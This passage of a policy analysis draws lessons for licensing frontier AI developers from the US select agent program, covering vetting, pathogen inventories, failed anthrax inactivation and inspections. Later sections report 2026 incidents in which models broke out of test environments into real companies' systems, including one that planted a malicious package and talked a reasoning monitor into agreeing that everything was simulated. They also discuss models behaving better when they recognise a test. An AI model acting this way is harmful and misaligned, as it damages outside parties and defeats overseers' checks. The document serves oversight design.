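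Evidence on American spies supports vetting people individually rather than by citizenship. Among those caught after 1990, 58 percent had relatives or close friends abroad, 57 percent acted solely out of divided loyalties, and only one person spied purely for money, according to research cited by the National Academies. But millions of loyal Americans also have family abroad. The research covered only US citizens, so a citizenship requirement would not have stopped any of these spies, and the findings cannot show whether foreigners are more likely to spy. It would be better to assess whether a foreign government could put pressure on someone, for example through relatives, and to let a person at risk do less sensitive work without ending their career.

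The FBI requires select agent applicants to be physically in the United States, but several leading AI developers have research offices abroad. A US regulator would need agreements with allied governments to check employees there, or the developer would have to deny its foreign offices access to the weights and the most powerful permissions.

Drafters of a new licensing law should also expect a slow start. In 2003 the FBI received only 11 percent of the applications by its deadline, and 41 percent of those that arrived over the following months lacked information or usable fingerprints. Two weeks before laboratories had to comply, the FBI cut the team handling applications from 18 people to nine. The government had to grant provisional access to people still waiting. For AI, provisional access could require a second person to be present.

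Developers have better data for continuing evaluation than laboratories do, because a computer system can log every file that an employee opens or tries to open. A developer could look for unusual copying, access unrelated to a person's project, and attempts to disable logs. These are more direct signs of theft than whether someone seems angry. But constant monitoring can intimidate staff, including those who want to report that their employer is being reckless.

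An assessment of "reliability" could easily become a way to punish employees who report safety problems. An engineer who argues with managers about safety, copies documents as evidence and contacts the government might look much like a disgruntled insider. The law should therefore forbid employers from counting a good-faith safety report against anyone's suitability, and let an outside official review any loss of access that follows such a report.

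California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. An engineer in another role who found the same problem might not be protected. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The select agent program has confidential hotlines open to anyone, but they have received no more than five reports in any year since 2015. A similar hotline for AI would cost little but might get little use.

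### When an AI agent has the access

All of these checks were designed for people. An AI agent that runs experiments may be able to read a model's weights, rewrite its training code and start new jobs, so it has access by any reasonable definition. It has no fingerprints, nationality or criminal record, and usually no former employer to contact. The select agent program has never had to deal with this problem, because the pathogens it regulates cannot work in a lab.

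The nearest thing to a background check for an AI model is a record of how it was made, including its training data, who changed it and whether its weights still match the version the developer tested. This record can reveal tampering but cannot show what the model will do, because developers do not fully understand what training has produced.

Tests of behavior can take the place of an interview, and here a model has some advantages over a person. A developer can put it in the same tempting situation thousands of times, with small variations, and no job applicant would tolerate that. The results still have limits. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this at 5 percent gives

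p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 test runs with no misbehavior, a developer could be 95 percent confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about three runs in 10,000. If the developer's agents did a million tasks a week, they could still misbehave in up to about 300 of them. This estimate holds only if the tests resemble real work and the model does not behave better when it recognizes a test.

That last assumption is doubtful. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions such as hiding information or secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement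 may therefore disappear in real use.

Researchers can also examine a model's internals, which give them much more to measure than a polygraph does. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This result is encouraging for a regulator that can demand full access, but the teams knew there was something to find, and a goal that arose by accident might be harder to recognize.

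Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and testing methods have since improved. No current test can certify that an agent deserves the trust an employer might place in a colleague of twenty years. In 2026, agents from several developers broke into real outside systems during security tests, so a developer should prepare for an approved agent to misbehave.

Ten thousand copies of one model could all fail in the same situation, because they share the same weights and a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. In the base-rate example, by contrast, one attacker among 8,902 people acts alone. A two-person rule therefore adds little protection if both approvers are copies of the same model. The second approver should be a person or, for routine actions, a different model that shares as little training as possible with the first.

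Approval should also end when the model changes. Three years is a reasonable term for a scientist, but an agent may behave differently once it gets new weights, tools or instructions, so the developer should test it again before restoring its access. Until it passes, the agent could work only under supervision, as cleaners do under the escort rule, with a vetted employee responsible for it and no way to reach the weights directly.

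No employee could follow thousands of agents at once, so software would have to do most of the monitoring, and the base-rate problem would return. If agents took a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in 1,000, people would have about 1,000 false alarms to review each day. But a false alarm about an agent does far less harm than one about a scientist, because suspending an innocent scientist can ruin a career. A developer can pause an agent, check its work and restart it an hour later. The developer can therefore set the monitor to flag much weaker evidence than an employer could fairly act on.

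## Containment, inventories and transfers

A scientist who passes every background check can still carry a live pathogen out of a secure room by mistake. The select agent program tries to prevent this with written plans, records of what each laboratory holds and government approval of each transfer.

### What the rules require

The regulations require each laboratory to have three plans. The security plan sets out how the laboratory keeps unapproved people away from its agents, and it must include at least three barriers around Tier 1 agents. The biosafety plan covers protective equipment, ventilation, waste handling and other means of keeping microbes inside the laboratory. The incident response plan covers thefts, spills and missing vials, as well as fires, storms and bomb threats. Each laboratory must review its plans every year and test them with drills or exercises.

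For every agent in long-term storage, the laboratory must record the strain, the number of vials, where they came from, where they are, and who took them out and why. It must recount a collection when moving it, when the lead scientist arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. Because these records track vials rather than microbes, the count would still be right if someone took a few cells from a vial, grew them elsewhere and returned the vial.

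To send an agent to another organization, the sender and recipient complete a joint form and wait for CDC or APHIS to approve it. The recipient's registration must cover that agent. An approval lasts 30 days. The recipient must confirm delivery within two business days and alert the program if a package is more than 48 hours late.

Pathogens that have been inactivated, meaning killed in a way that preserves their proteins or DNA, are largely exempt from these controls. Scientists often inactivate a pathogen so that colleagues can use it to develop vaccines or tests in an ordinary laboratory. The dead pathogen is no longer a select agent, so the recipient needs no registration. This exemption is sensible, but it is safe only if the inactivation worked.

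### Anthrax at CDC, June 2014

On June 5, 2014, a scientist at a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta prepared samples of eight select agents, including anthrax, to test a faster way of identifying bacteria. The equipment for this was in laboratories with fewer protections, so the scientist had to kill the bacteria first. According to CDC (2014), the scientist used a chemical method that another CDC laboratory had used on *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, anthrax forms spores, dormant cells that can survive treatments that kill ordinary bacteria.

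The scientist spread some of each sample on a plate of nutrients and checked for growth after 24 hours, although the other laboratory waited 48. Nothing had grown, so the samples went to the less protected laboratories. On June 13, a colleague found anthrax growing on one of the plates. The first scientist had meant to sterilize and discard the plates after the first day, but had trouble opening the sterilizer door and put them back in the incubator. CDC concluded that nobody would have discovered the mistake if the door had opened.

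CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff. None developed symptoms. The real danger was probably very small, because the samples that left the secure laboratory had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, compared with only ten minutes for the sample on the plate. In a later experiment, only four colonies grew from 50,000 spores treated for 24 hours.

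CDC's investigators mainly blamed the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. The scientist had also used a virulent strain when a harmless one would have worked. The same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in 2006 and had responded by requiring the lead scientist's signature on shipments of DNA from dangerous bacteria. The 2014 samples were protein extracts, and nobody followed that procedure.

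In July, Frieden halted all transfers out of CDC's high-containment laboratories until each had corrected its procedures. That December, CDC scientists mixed up live and inactivated Ebola samples and sent the live ones to a less protected laboratory, but nobody caught the disease.

### Smallpox in a cold room, July 2014

On July 1, 2014, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientist was clearing out a shared cold room on the NIH campus in Maryland before an office move. The scientist found 12 cardboard boxes in a back corner containing 327 glass vials, six of them labeled as smallpox. An international agreement allows only two laboratories, one at CDC and one in Russia, to hold that virus. Some of the vials contained live virus, according to GAO.

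FDA (2016) concluded from the labels that the vials dated from about 1946 to 1964, so they were older than the building. NIH transferred the division that worked there to FDA in 1972, and several FDA laboratories shared the cold room from 1992. No one person was responsible for everything in it. FDA did not make a complete inventory in 1980, when the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated, or in 2003, when the select agent rules took effect.

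No one told NIH's responsible official for about five hours. An FDA manager then carried the vials to another building by hand, in a cardboard box sealed with packing tape, contrary to CDC guidelines. The inventory rules could not have revealed these vials because laboratories can only record materials they know they have.

### Live anthrax from Dugway, 2004 to 2015

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, grew anthrax spores, killed them with gamma radiation and supplied them to laboratories that develop defenses against biological weapons. On May 22, 2015, a private company told CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that Dugway had produced 86 lots of supposedly dead anthrax since 2004. It had tested every lot and issued a "death certificate" for each. Staff retested the 33 lots Dugway still had, using a new CDC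 method, and found live spores in 17.

Samples from those 17 lots had gone to 194 laboratories in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, in 575 shipments by GAO's count. Dugway supplied only some of the laboratories directly, and GAO classed 88 as primary recipients and 106 as secondary ones. In July 2015, two months after the discovery, the Pentagon's review still counted only 86 outside laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. Tracing the rest took several months. No one is known to have become infected.

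The Army found several problems but no single cause. Equipment had malfunctioned, and Defense Department laboratories had irradiated samples containing large numbers of spores without raising the dose to match. When a lot failed its test at Dugway, staff irradiated it again until it passed, and repeated failures did not lead to a review. The Army also found that some staff had manipulated or carelessly prepared the documents supporting the death certificates. Spores may also repair themselves after irradiation, so a lot could pass its test and later contain live spores, but the evidence for this is limited.

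Even a careful laboratory would have had trouble, because a test uses up whatever it examines. If a lot contains k live spores, spread at random, and the laboratory tests a fraction f of it, the chance of missing them all is

(1 − f)^k

GAO found that laboratories test between 1 and 50 percent of a sample. If a sample contains ten live spores and a laboratory tests 5 percent of it, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, even if every live spore in the tested portion grows. A laboratory can be certain only if it tests the whole sample, which leaves nothing to ship.

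The Army's investigators called the legal standard of zero live spores unattainable and suggested exempting amounts too small to infect anyone. That rule would be more realistic, but spores can multiply, unlike the toxins that the program exempts in small amounts.

### Why nobody knew how often this happened

In August 2016, GAO reported on failures to inactivate select agents from 2003 through 2015. The program initially reported 10 incidents to GAO. GAO then reviewed the program's database and found 11 more.

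The true total was unknown for three reasons. First, the reporting form had no place to record that inactivation had failed, so officials could not search for such cases. Second, laboratories generally did not have to report failures with pathogens that were neither select agents nor genetically engineered. GAO learned of one failure, with tuberculosis bacteria, that only the laboratory had known about. Third, neither the program nor the main safety guides defined inactivation, so researchers could disagree about whether an incident had occurred. Health officials added that a laboratory may never notice a failure if it does not test the material and nobody falls ill.

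GAO could not calculate a failure rate either, because nobody counted how often laboratories inactivated pathogens. The 21 incidents therefore do not show whether failures were common or rare.

The 21 cases still show how confidence can replace checking. At one university, a heating block failed to reach the right temperature, and staff removed live bacteria from containment without testing them. Officials there explained that they had done this step "thousands of times" without trouble. Some laboratories relied on a chemical that a 2004 paper had reported as effective. Other researchers later found that it failed to inactivate Ebola in 67 percent of samples, but the program did not warn laboratories until January 2016, after GAO had raised the problem. (The program's response to the 21 incidents was also inconsistent.)

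The three best-known cases exposed the same weakness in the controls, which applied only to material that someone had correctly identified as a live select agent. CDC and Dugway wrongly believed their anthrax was dead, and FDA did not know it had smallpox. The problems were discovered because of a jammed door at CDC, a customer's test of Dugway's anthrax and an office move at FDA, not through the program's own controls.

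In 2017 the program tightened its rules to require that a laboratory confirm with data that its inactivation method works, keep records of each use and send a signed certificate with the material. This should make mistakes easier to trace, but the live anthrax that Dugway shipped by mistake also came with certificates.

### How well developers protect model weights

An AI developer needs to contain both the weights, which someone could steal, and the running agents, which could act on systems outside the company.

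RAND, a research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A developer at the first level can stop amateurs, one at the third can stop criminal groups and insiders, and one at the fifth can stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

Developers have claimed security well below RAND's fifth level. The standard that Anthropic adopted for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was meant to stop most attackers, including organized criminals, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically target the company. The 2025 versions of Google's framework recommended roughly RAND's fourth level for a future model that could automate AI research, but this recommendation doesn't describe Google's current security.

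Independent evidence of security is more limited. Leading developers hold certificates such as ISO 27001, for which outside auditors check how a company manages information security. These audits do not show that the company could stop a foreign intelligence service from copying its model weights. A licensing agency would need its own testers, with permission to try to break in.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

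Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, which would further delay a thief. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a thief could take at most 10 gigabytes a day unnoticed, copying the whole model would take at least 100 days.

Anthropic admits that this effort largely missed one area: tests, especially those in environments that other companies had built.

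### The tests that were not sealed

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computer systems, normally in a practice environment with no connection to the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from such an environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

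The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The company had contacted two of them, and neither had noticed the access. Meta and Google had similar incidents, reported in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

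Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of records it should have included. In August the company found those records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records, using software to flag 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and found nothing else as serious. GAO found that the select agent program's first count of failed inactivations was also too low.

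In all four incidents, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the tests. Neither company knew that the connection was open. The instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. The models also lacked the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's public versions, which is normal when a developer is measuring what a model can do.

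Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning how far the models act as their developers intend. It argued that the models had reason to think their targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September after a longer investigation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

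Claude Mythos 5 worried the investigators most. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where 15 real systems installed it, and then entered a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. But when researchers replayed parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, its behavior barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

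Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped when it realized its target was real, but it continued in most replays, so its stopping may have been luck.

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, similarly described OpenAI's agents as seeking a score, not pursuing a longer-term scheme, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to its records and staff. Outside review matters here because Anthropic's account of its own models changed so much in two months.

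In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer Claude models did so about 30 percent of the time, which is still too often for a regulator to rely on their judgment.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to isolate each environment and verify the settings before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision, to run a monitor that can end the exercise, and to tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. OpenAI went further for training. It paused work on its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access in September 2026, and frontier training now runs with no live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

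### How far the Dugway comparison goes

Dugway's customers handled live anthrax with few precautions because Dugway had certified it as dead. Anthropic let models attack whatever they could reach because it thought they could reach only a simulation. In both cases, people relaxed other protections because of a belief nobody had adequately checked, and the mistake lasted for months or years. Dugway arguably checked more, since it tested every lot, but its test could miss live spores.

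The comparison fails in three ways. First, a false statement to a model can change what the model does, whereas a false death certificate has no effect on a spore. Anthropic's instructions gave the models a reason, or at least an excuse, to treat real companies as imaginary. A developer therefore has to give accurate information to the model as well as to its own staff.

Second, an open internet connection is much easier to detect than a few live spores. An engineer can try to reach the internet from inside the test environment before every run, without using anything up. This basic check would probably have revealed Anthropic's problem. It would not have revealed OpenAI's, because that environment was closed until the models found a way out. Testing cannot prove that a capable model will never find an unknown flaw, just as sampling cannot prove that a whole batch of anthrax is dead.

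Third, unlike a spore, a model can persuade an inspector that it is harmless. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning on the incidents, it found that the monitor would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's argument that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too. This weakens the usual case for adding layers of protection. If three safeguards each miss one escape in ten, and fail independently, all three will miss only one in a thousand (0.1³). If the same false argument defeats two of them, the figure could be closer to one in a hundred. At least one layer should therefore block network traffic regardless of what the model writes. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can stop an action before it happens, did catch these behaviors reliably.

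The Army's criticism of the zero-spore rule is relevant to AI licenses because a developer cannot honestly certify that an environment is escape-proof. A license could instead require the developer to certify which connections it tested, when it tested them, and who tried to break out, and to show that a second barrier would limit the harm if the first failed.

### An inventory of copies and agents

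The select agent inventory would need two counterparts, because a file of weights in storage and an agent at work present different dangers.

| What a laboratory records | For a copy of the weights | For a running agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent and its strain | The file's digital fingerprint and the model it came from | The model version, its instructions and its tools |
| The number of vials and where they are | Every storage location, including backups | The number of copies running, and on which computers |
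| Who took a vial out, and why | Who copied or loaded the file, and for which project | Who started the agent, and what it may reach or change |
| What happened to the vial | Proof of deletion, or the next location | When it stopped, and any jobs it left running |

Software could keep most of these records automatically. But the smallpox vials show that records can be incomplete, so the developer should also search for unrecorded copies. A program could scan every storage system for files whose fingerprints match a registered model. It would miss a copy that someone had compressed or retrained, so it should also flag very large files that nobody can explain. As in a laboratory, the developer should repeat the search when a project leader leaves or a data center closes. These searches would not find copies that had already left the company's systems.

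Each running agent should have a named person responsible for it. The contents of FDA's cold room had no such person. If an agent can start other agents, the record should show which one started which, so that whoever stops the first can find and stop the others. The developer should also compare the log with the actual network traffic. This would reveal a false entry like Anthropic's within minutes, because an agent listed as having no internet access would be producing internet traffic.

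The regulator would have to define these entries. GAO's findings suggest that nobody will be able to count how often agents cross a boundary if the form has no field for it or leaves "boundary" undefined. Developers should also report how many tests they run, so that the regulator can calculate an incident rate.

### Permission to move a model

A developer that wanted to send weights to another company's data center would apply to the regulator, as a laboratory does before transferring a select agent. The application would identify the file by its fingerprint, and the receiving site's registration would have to cover models of that kind. The recipient would check the fingerprint on arrival and confirm to the regulator that it matched. If the transfer was meant to relocate the model rather than create a second copy, the sender would then delete its own.

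A developer could copy weights freely among its approved data centers, as long as it logged each copy, and apply for approval only to send them elsewhere. Requiring approval for every copy would be as unworkable as requiring an amendment for every new chip. Under select agent rules, a laboratory similarly keeps its own records of movements within its registration.

Some laboratories that received anthrax from Dugway passed it on to others. A company that receives model weights should need a new approval before passing them on, even if it has compressed the model or trained it further. The developer should also be able to name every site that holds a copy within hours. Laboratories could remove killed anthrax from the select agent system by certifying it themselves. If a developer wants a powerful model exempted as harmless, someone outside the company should check the claim first.

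A transfer rule that covered only weights would miss incidents like Anthropic's. A testing partner can run an exercise while the weights stay on the developer's computers, because the model receives information and sends commands over a connection. The agent is then acting in an environment that another company built and may have misconfigured. The rule should therefore also apply when a developer connects a powerful agent, without its usual safeguards, to someone else's systems. The partner would need a registration covering that work, and both companies would have to test separately what the agent can reach, then sign a statement of what they found.

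## Inspections

The select agent program sends inspectors to check each laboratory's rooms, records and staff against the regulations.

### Kinds of visit

The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. CDC led 119, APHIS led 24, and the two agencies did the other 53 together. APHIS inspects CDC's own laboratories so that CDC does not inspect itself. The table counts each visit once, by its main purpose.

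| Type | What inspectors review | Visits in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New registration | The application, with all rooms and documents, before the program decides on it | 5 |
| Renewal | The whole registration, typically every three years | 24 |
| Verification | The parts of a registration most likely to have problems, often including earlier faults | 141 |
| Amendment | New rooms and other changes that need a visit before approval | 15 |
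| Maximum containment | Laboratories that work at the highest level of containment | 9 |
| Compliance | A specific problem, such as an incident or a complaint | 2 |

Renewals bunch together in some years, such as 2022, when there were 120. The Federal Select Agent Program's published figures on inspection reports imply about 169 inspections in 2025. A lapse in government funding limited the program's work for 43 days that autumn, which may explain part of the decline in inspections.

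Inspections generally last about three days, according to CDC, whose inspectors travel about once a month. They work in teams, so one member might review records while another drafts the findings. The team uses a checklist for the type of inspection, such as a renewal. The Federal Select Agent Program's security checklist has the text of each regulation beside a statement that the inspector marks yes, no or not applicable, with space for comments. The first item is that nobody has access to an agent without passing the FBI check.

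Inspectors compare the inventory with the vials, read training and entry records, and check that alarms work and that air flows into the laboratory, not out of it. For biosafety, they also rely on a federal safety handbook and the NIH guidelines. According to *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017), a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), departures from those two documents made up 73 percent of CDC's biosafety findings from 2013 to 2015.

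HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018) found that laboratories mostly inspected themselves each year as required, but that CDC could do more to make these inspections effective.

### How the program grades and closes findings

The Federal Select Agent Program calls a breach of the regulations a departure, and grades each one as low, moderate or serious. Its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* gives inadequate warning signs as an example of a low departure, and a false ceiling that an intruder could climb over without special tools as an example of a moderate one. Serious departures include working with an agent in an unregistered room and refusing to let inspectors in.

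Inspectors found 3,447 departures from the select agent regulations between 2019 and 2023, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*. About 75 percent were low in severity and 5 percent were serious. Biosafety accounted for 44 percent, far more than security, records or training.

The team briefs the laboratory's managers at the end of the visit. Program staff then decide the grades, consult lawyers if a rule is unclear, and send a written report within 30 business days. If something needs urgent correction, they write to the laboratory within 10 business days, and it has another 10 to respond. They sent such urgent notices only twice in 2025.

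To close a finding, the laboratory uploads evidence that it has fixed the problem, and the program decides whether the evidence is good enough. A "conditionally closed" status covers problems that the laboratory has not adequately fixed but that need no further action for now. A measure of safety based on closed findings should therefore exclude these.

A laboratory with several serious or repeated departures from the regulations has 30 days to resolve them, or it can volunteer for a corrective action plan with a longer timetable and regular progress reports. If it does neither, it risks suspension. Only two organizations had such plans in 2024, and one of the plans had started in 2020.

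The average number of departures per inspection fell from 4.2 in 2019 to 3.1 in 2023. The inspector general's figures for CDC's inspections from 2013 to 2015 average 16 per inspection. Laboratories have probably improved, but it is hard to believe they improved that much. Many inspections now cover only selected parts of a registration, and the program separately recorded 1,267 "general concerns" that weren't yet departures from 2019 to 2023.

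### Whether surprise visits find more

Bjork and Sosin (2017), in *Characterization of Departures from Regulatory Requirements Identified During Inspections*, analyzed 2,267 findings from 296 inspections that the CDC led in 2014 and 2015. They gave each finding a risk level and a score for how severe it seemed. About half the findings concerned biosafety, and about half concerned security.

Findings from unannounced visits were more likely to be higher-risk than those from announced visits. For biosafety, 21 percent of findings from unannounced visits were higher-risk, compared with 12 percent from announced ones. For security, the figures were 18 and 7 percent. Laboratories that have notice probably fix their worst problems before the inspectors arrive.

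But CDC did not choose at random which laboratories to surprise. It aimed to make about 30 percent of its inspections unannounced, and the inspector general found that it had no formal policy for choosing them. If inspectors tended to surprise laboratories they already had doubts about, they would have found more serious problems there anyway. The comparison is also less fair because visits to new laboratories and new rooms, where work had often not begun, were always announced.

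The program's later figures offer a rough second test, because it stopped making unannounced visits during the pandemic and then resumed them.

| | Inspections | Unannounced | Serious departures per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 189 | 48% | 30 |
| 2020 | 149 | 11% | 23 |
| 2021 | 206 | 0% | 17 |
| 2022 | 198 | 2% | 6 |
| 2023 | 198 | 41% | 14 |

Serious departures fell while surprise visits were rare, then more than doubled when surprise visits resumed in 2023. This fits Bjork and Sosin's result only imperfectly, because inspectors found more serious departures in 2021, when there were no surprise visits, than in 2023. Some inspections in those years were also partly or wholly remote. The fairest comparison is between 2019 and 2023, when the share of surprise visits was similar, and it suggests that serious problems became less common.

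The evidence for unannounced inspections is imperfect, but the reasoning behind them is sound and they cost little more than announced ones. The program seems to agree, since 62 percent of its inspections from January to July 2024 were unannounced, including some at laboratories with the highest containment level.

Bjork and Sosin also found large differences between types of organization. Commercial laboratories had a median risk score of 17 per inspection, compared with 10 for universities and 8 for state and local government laboratories. Inspections at the highest level of containment had a median biosafety risk score of 13, compared with 5 elsewhere, but a lower security score. They suggested matching inspections to each laboratory's risk. The finding about commercial laboratories is a mild warning for AI licensing, because almost every license holder would be a company.

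### Checklists and judgment

In the summer of 2015, after the anthrax shipments from Dugway, CDC's director ordered a 90-day review of CDC's part of the program. According to CDC's *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, some laboratories had complained that inspectors varied in their skills and approach. The review also found that between 20 and 30 percent of final inspection reports missed the 30-day target. The reviewers relied on the complaints about inspectors, even though an inspected organization has a reason to blame the inspector. They did not measure the variation, which they could have done by sending two teams to the same laboratory and comparing their findings.

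The reviewers recommended turning checklist items into measurements where possible, and giving inspectors more training and coordination on the items that still needed judgment. They also wanted a trial of severity scores, because the program had no clear way to tell a laboratory how serious a finding was. The program now scores every departure from the requirements. It issued all its reports on time from 2022 to 2024, but the funding lapse delayed 19 reports in 2025.

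Anderson-Samways and Acharya list several advantages of checklists. Laboratories know what the rules require, inspectors need less expertise, and even experts are less likely to miss a step in complicated work. Checklists also make it easier to treat laboratories equally, which matters if one may lose its license.

Dugway shows the weakness of checklists. An inspector with a list could have ticked off the site's tests and certificates without asking, as a more curious inspector might have, why some lots kept failing. Checklists also encourage inspectors to spend time on what is easy to check, and three-quarters of the program's findings are of low severity.

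Relying on judgment requires better inspectors, though, and produces decisions that are harder to predict or appeal. One former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that even in biology, inspectors often cannot keep up with the latest research. This would be a bigger problem in AI, where methods change faster.

An AI regulator should use checklists for questions that have a right answer, such as whether two people must authorize a copy of the weights. Inspectors should use their judgment to decide whether a developer's tests were hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability, because any fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. They could become more consistent with one another by grading the same sample cases each year and discussing where they disagree.

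### What an AI inspector would examine

A data center keeps its own records of the jobs it runs. An inspector could compare these with the developer's list of registered projects and ask about any large job missing from the list, much as a laboratory inspector compares vials with an inventory. The inspector could then pick a few changes to a model and use the experiment logs to find out who or what proposed each one, which tests it passed and who approved it.

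The inspector should check access records to see whether former employees and finished projects still have working permissions. Testers working for the regulator should also try to copy a harmless file that the system protects as if it were model weights, because a written security policy doesn't show whether the controls work.

A developer's summary of its evaluation results may leave out failed runs or describe a test that was too easy. The inspector should choose a few results, watch the developer repeat them, and then add new questions of the same kind.

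**Decisions made without a person.** The inspector doesn't need to read every decision to estimate how many were automated. If the true share is p and the inspector checks n decisions at random, the estimate will usually fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of it. An inspector who checked 400 of Google DeepMind's bundles of code changes could confirm its figure of 11.9 percent fully autonomous to within about 3 percentage points. The harder task is deciding what to count, since hasty approvals appear in the log as human decisions. A simple average could also mislead. One unreviewed change to a model's training goals may matter more than a thousand unreviewed bug fixes, so the inspector should sample the most consequential decisions more heavily.

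Engineers should be able to speak to inspectors without a manager present. An inspector could ask an engineer how the latest version of a model came into use, then compare the answer with the log. Engineers can also report things that logs don't record, such as pressure to finish a safety test by Friday.

A three-day visit every year or so would not be enough, because a model could change many times between visits. The regulator would need permanent read-only access to the main logs, copies that the developer could not edit, and visits to check anything the logs do not record. Permanent access would also create a security risk, because anyone who broke into the regulator's systems would learn a great deal about several companies at once.

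CDC received about $21.5 million in fiscal year 2016 to oversee roughly 275 organizations under the select agent program, or less than $80,000 each. An AI regulator would have to spend far more on each license holder, but it would have far fewer to oversee and could keep a small team permanently at each one.

### What each level of access can show

A laboratory must let inspectors into any room where it works with select agents and let them copy its records. Outside testers of AI models often have much less access, which limits what they can establish.

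| Access | What an outsider can establish | What could still be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sending questions to the public version | Whether an ordinary user can get harmful help from it | Abilities that the safeguards block, and stronger models that only the company uses |
| A version without safeguards, with tools and its full written reasoning | Much more of what the model can do when it tries | Abilities it does not show, and reasoning it does not write down |
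| The weights, with permission to examine and retrain them | Whether this is the registered model, and whether further training brings out an ability it was not showing | Why the model turned out this way, and what the company does with it |
| Training data, logs and staff as well | How the company made the model, and how much AI systems contributed | Work that the company kept out of its records |

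With only the first level of access, a tester can prove that a model is able to do something but not that it is unable, because another tester with a better prompt might succeed. Retraining the model gives stronger evidence of inability. If it still fails after the tester has trained it on good examples of the task, it probably lacks the ability and is not just declining to use it.

The auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues supports giving inspectors both the weights and the training data, but it had only four teams, too few to show how much each kind of access contributed.

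The last row matters most for a license on automated research, because an inspector could test a finished model for months without learning whether people or AI agents had designed it. The deeper levels also increase the risk of theft, so inspectors should work on the developer's premises and computers and follow the same two-person rule as its staff. They should be allowed to take their findings with them, but not the weights.

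### Models that recognize a test

A laboratory may behave better when it knows that inspectors are coming. A model can do the same if it recognizes a test, as the OpenAI model that Schoen and colleagues trained often did. Unannounced inspections would not solve this problem, because the model reacts to the test itself rather than to advance notice.

Suppose that a model breaks its rules in 1 percent of real tasks, recognizes 90 percent of tests, and always behaves well when it does. If r is the real rate and a is the share of tests it recognizes, the tester will measure

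r × (1 − a) = 1% × 0.1 = 0.1%

and conclude that the model is ten times safer than it is. The tester could correct the figure if a were known. Researchers usually estimate it by reading the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model can recognize a test without writing so.

Testers can make their tests more realistic, for instance by copying tasks from the company's own work, but a more capable model may notice smaller clues that it is being tested. They can also examine the model's internals for signs that it has recognized a test, which requires access to the weights. Inspectors of automated research can do better by checking logs of the agents' real work, which show how the agents behaved outside staged tests, provided that the logs are complete. Inspectors would still need staged tests for dangerous situations that have not come up yet, because the logs can't show how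 an agent would behave in them.

Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one, as Claude Mythos 5 appeared to do when it attacked real systems in 2026. A regulator should therefore be wary of any safety argument that depends on a model correctly identifying whether its situation is real.

### Outside testing in late 2026

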